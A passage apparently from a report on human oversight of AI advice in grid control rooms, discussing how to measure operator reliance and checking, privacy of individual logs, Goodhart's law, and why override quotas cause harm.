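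Such a system counts accepting an answer as a sign of trust, whether the answer is right or wrong. In a control room, it therefore cannot distinguish an operator who checks ten good recommendations and accepts them all from one who accepts them without reading. To tell them apart, the software would need to detect whether the operator checked, and a warning could then point to the missing check.

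Adaptive systems should be judged by their effect on decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does this by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance when an assistant adapts to the user's trust, including when the AI is overconfident. A simpler option is to adapt the display to the situation instead of the operator. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low. This requires accurate confidence figures but avoids having to guess what the operator is thinking.

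### Surveillance and targets

A log detailed enough to show whether operators check the AI's advice also shows how fast each of them works, so staff may object to it for the same reason they might object to individual test results. *Adoption Telemetry* reports only on groups above a minimum size, but concedes that this makes small teams, such as a control room's eight operators, impossible to measure.

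A small control room could instead give individual records only to the evaluators and the operators themselves, delete them after a fixed period, and agree with staff on when a safety investigator may see them. Without such protection, few operators will enter "I had no time to check", one of the most useful reasons they can give, because it could count against them.

Even a fair metric can stop working once it becomes a target, a problem called Goodhart's law. *Adoption Telemetry* warns that people who know their use of AI is being measured can use it just for show. If managers require operators to open the substation drawing before accepting a plan, the share who do so may rise from 60% to 98% while the typical viewing time falls from 40 seconds to three.

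Requiring operators to meet an override target could do direct harm. In calm weather, the assistant in the running example gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Operators who had to override 10% would need to reject 100, including at least 80 good ones. Managers who want more careful checking would do better to give operators time for it and judge the result by how many errors remain in the reviewed sample of accepted advice.
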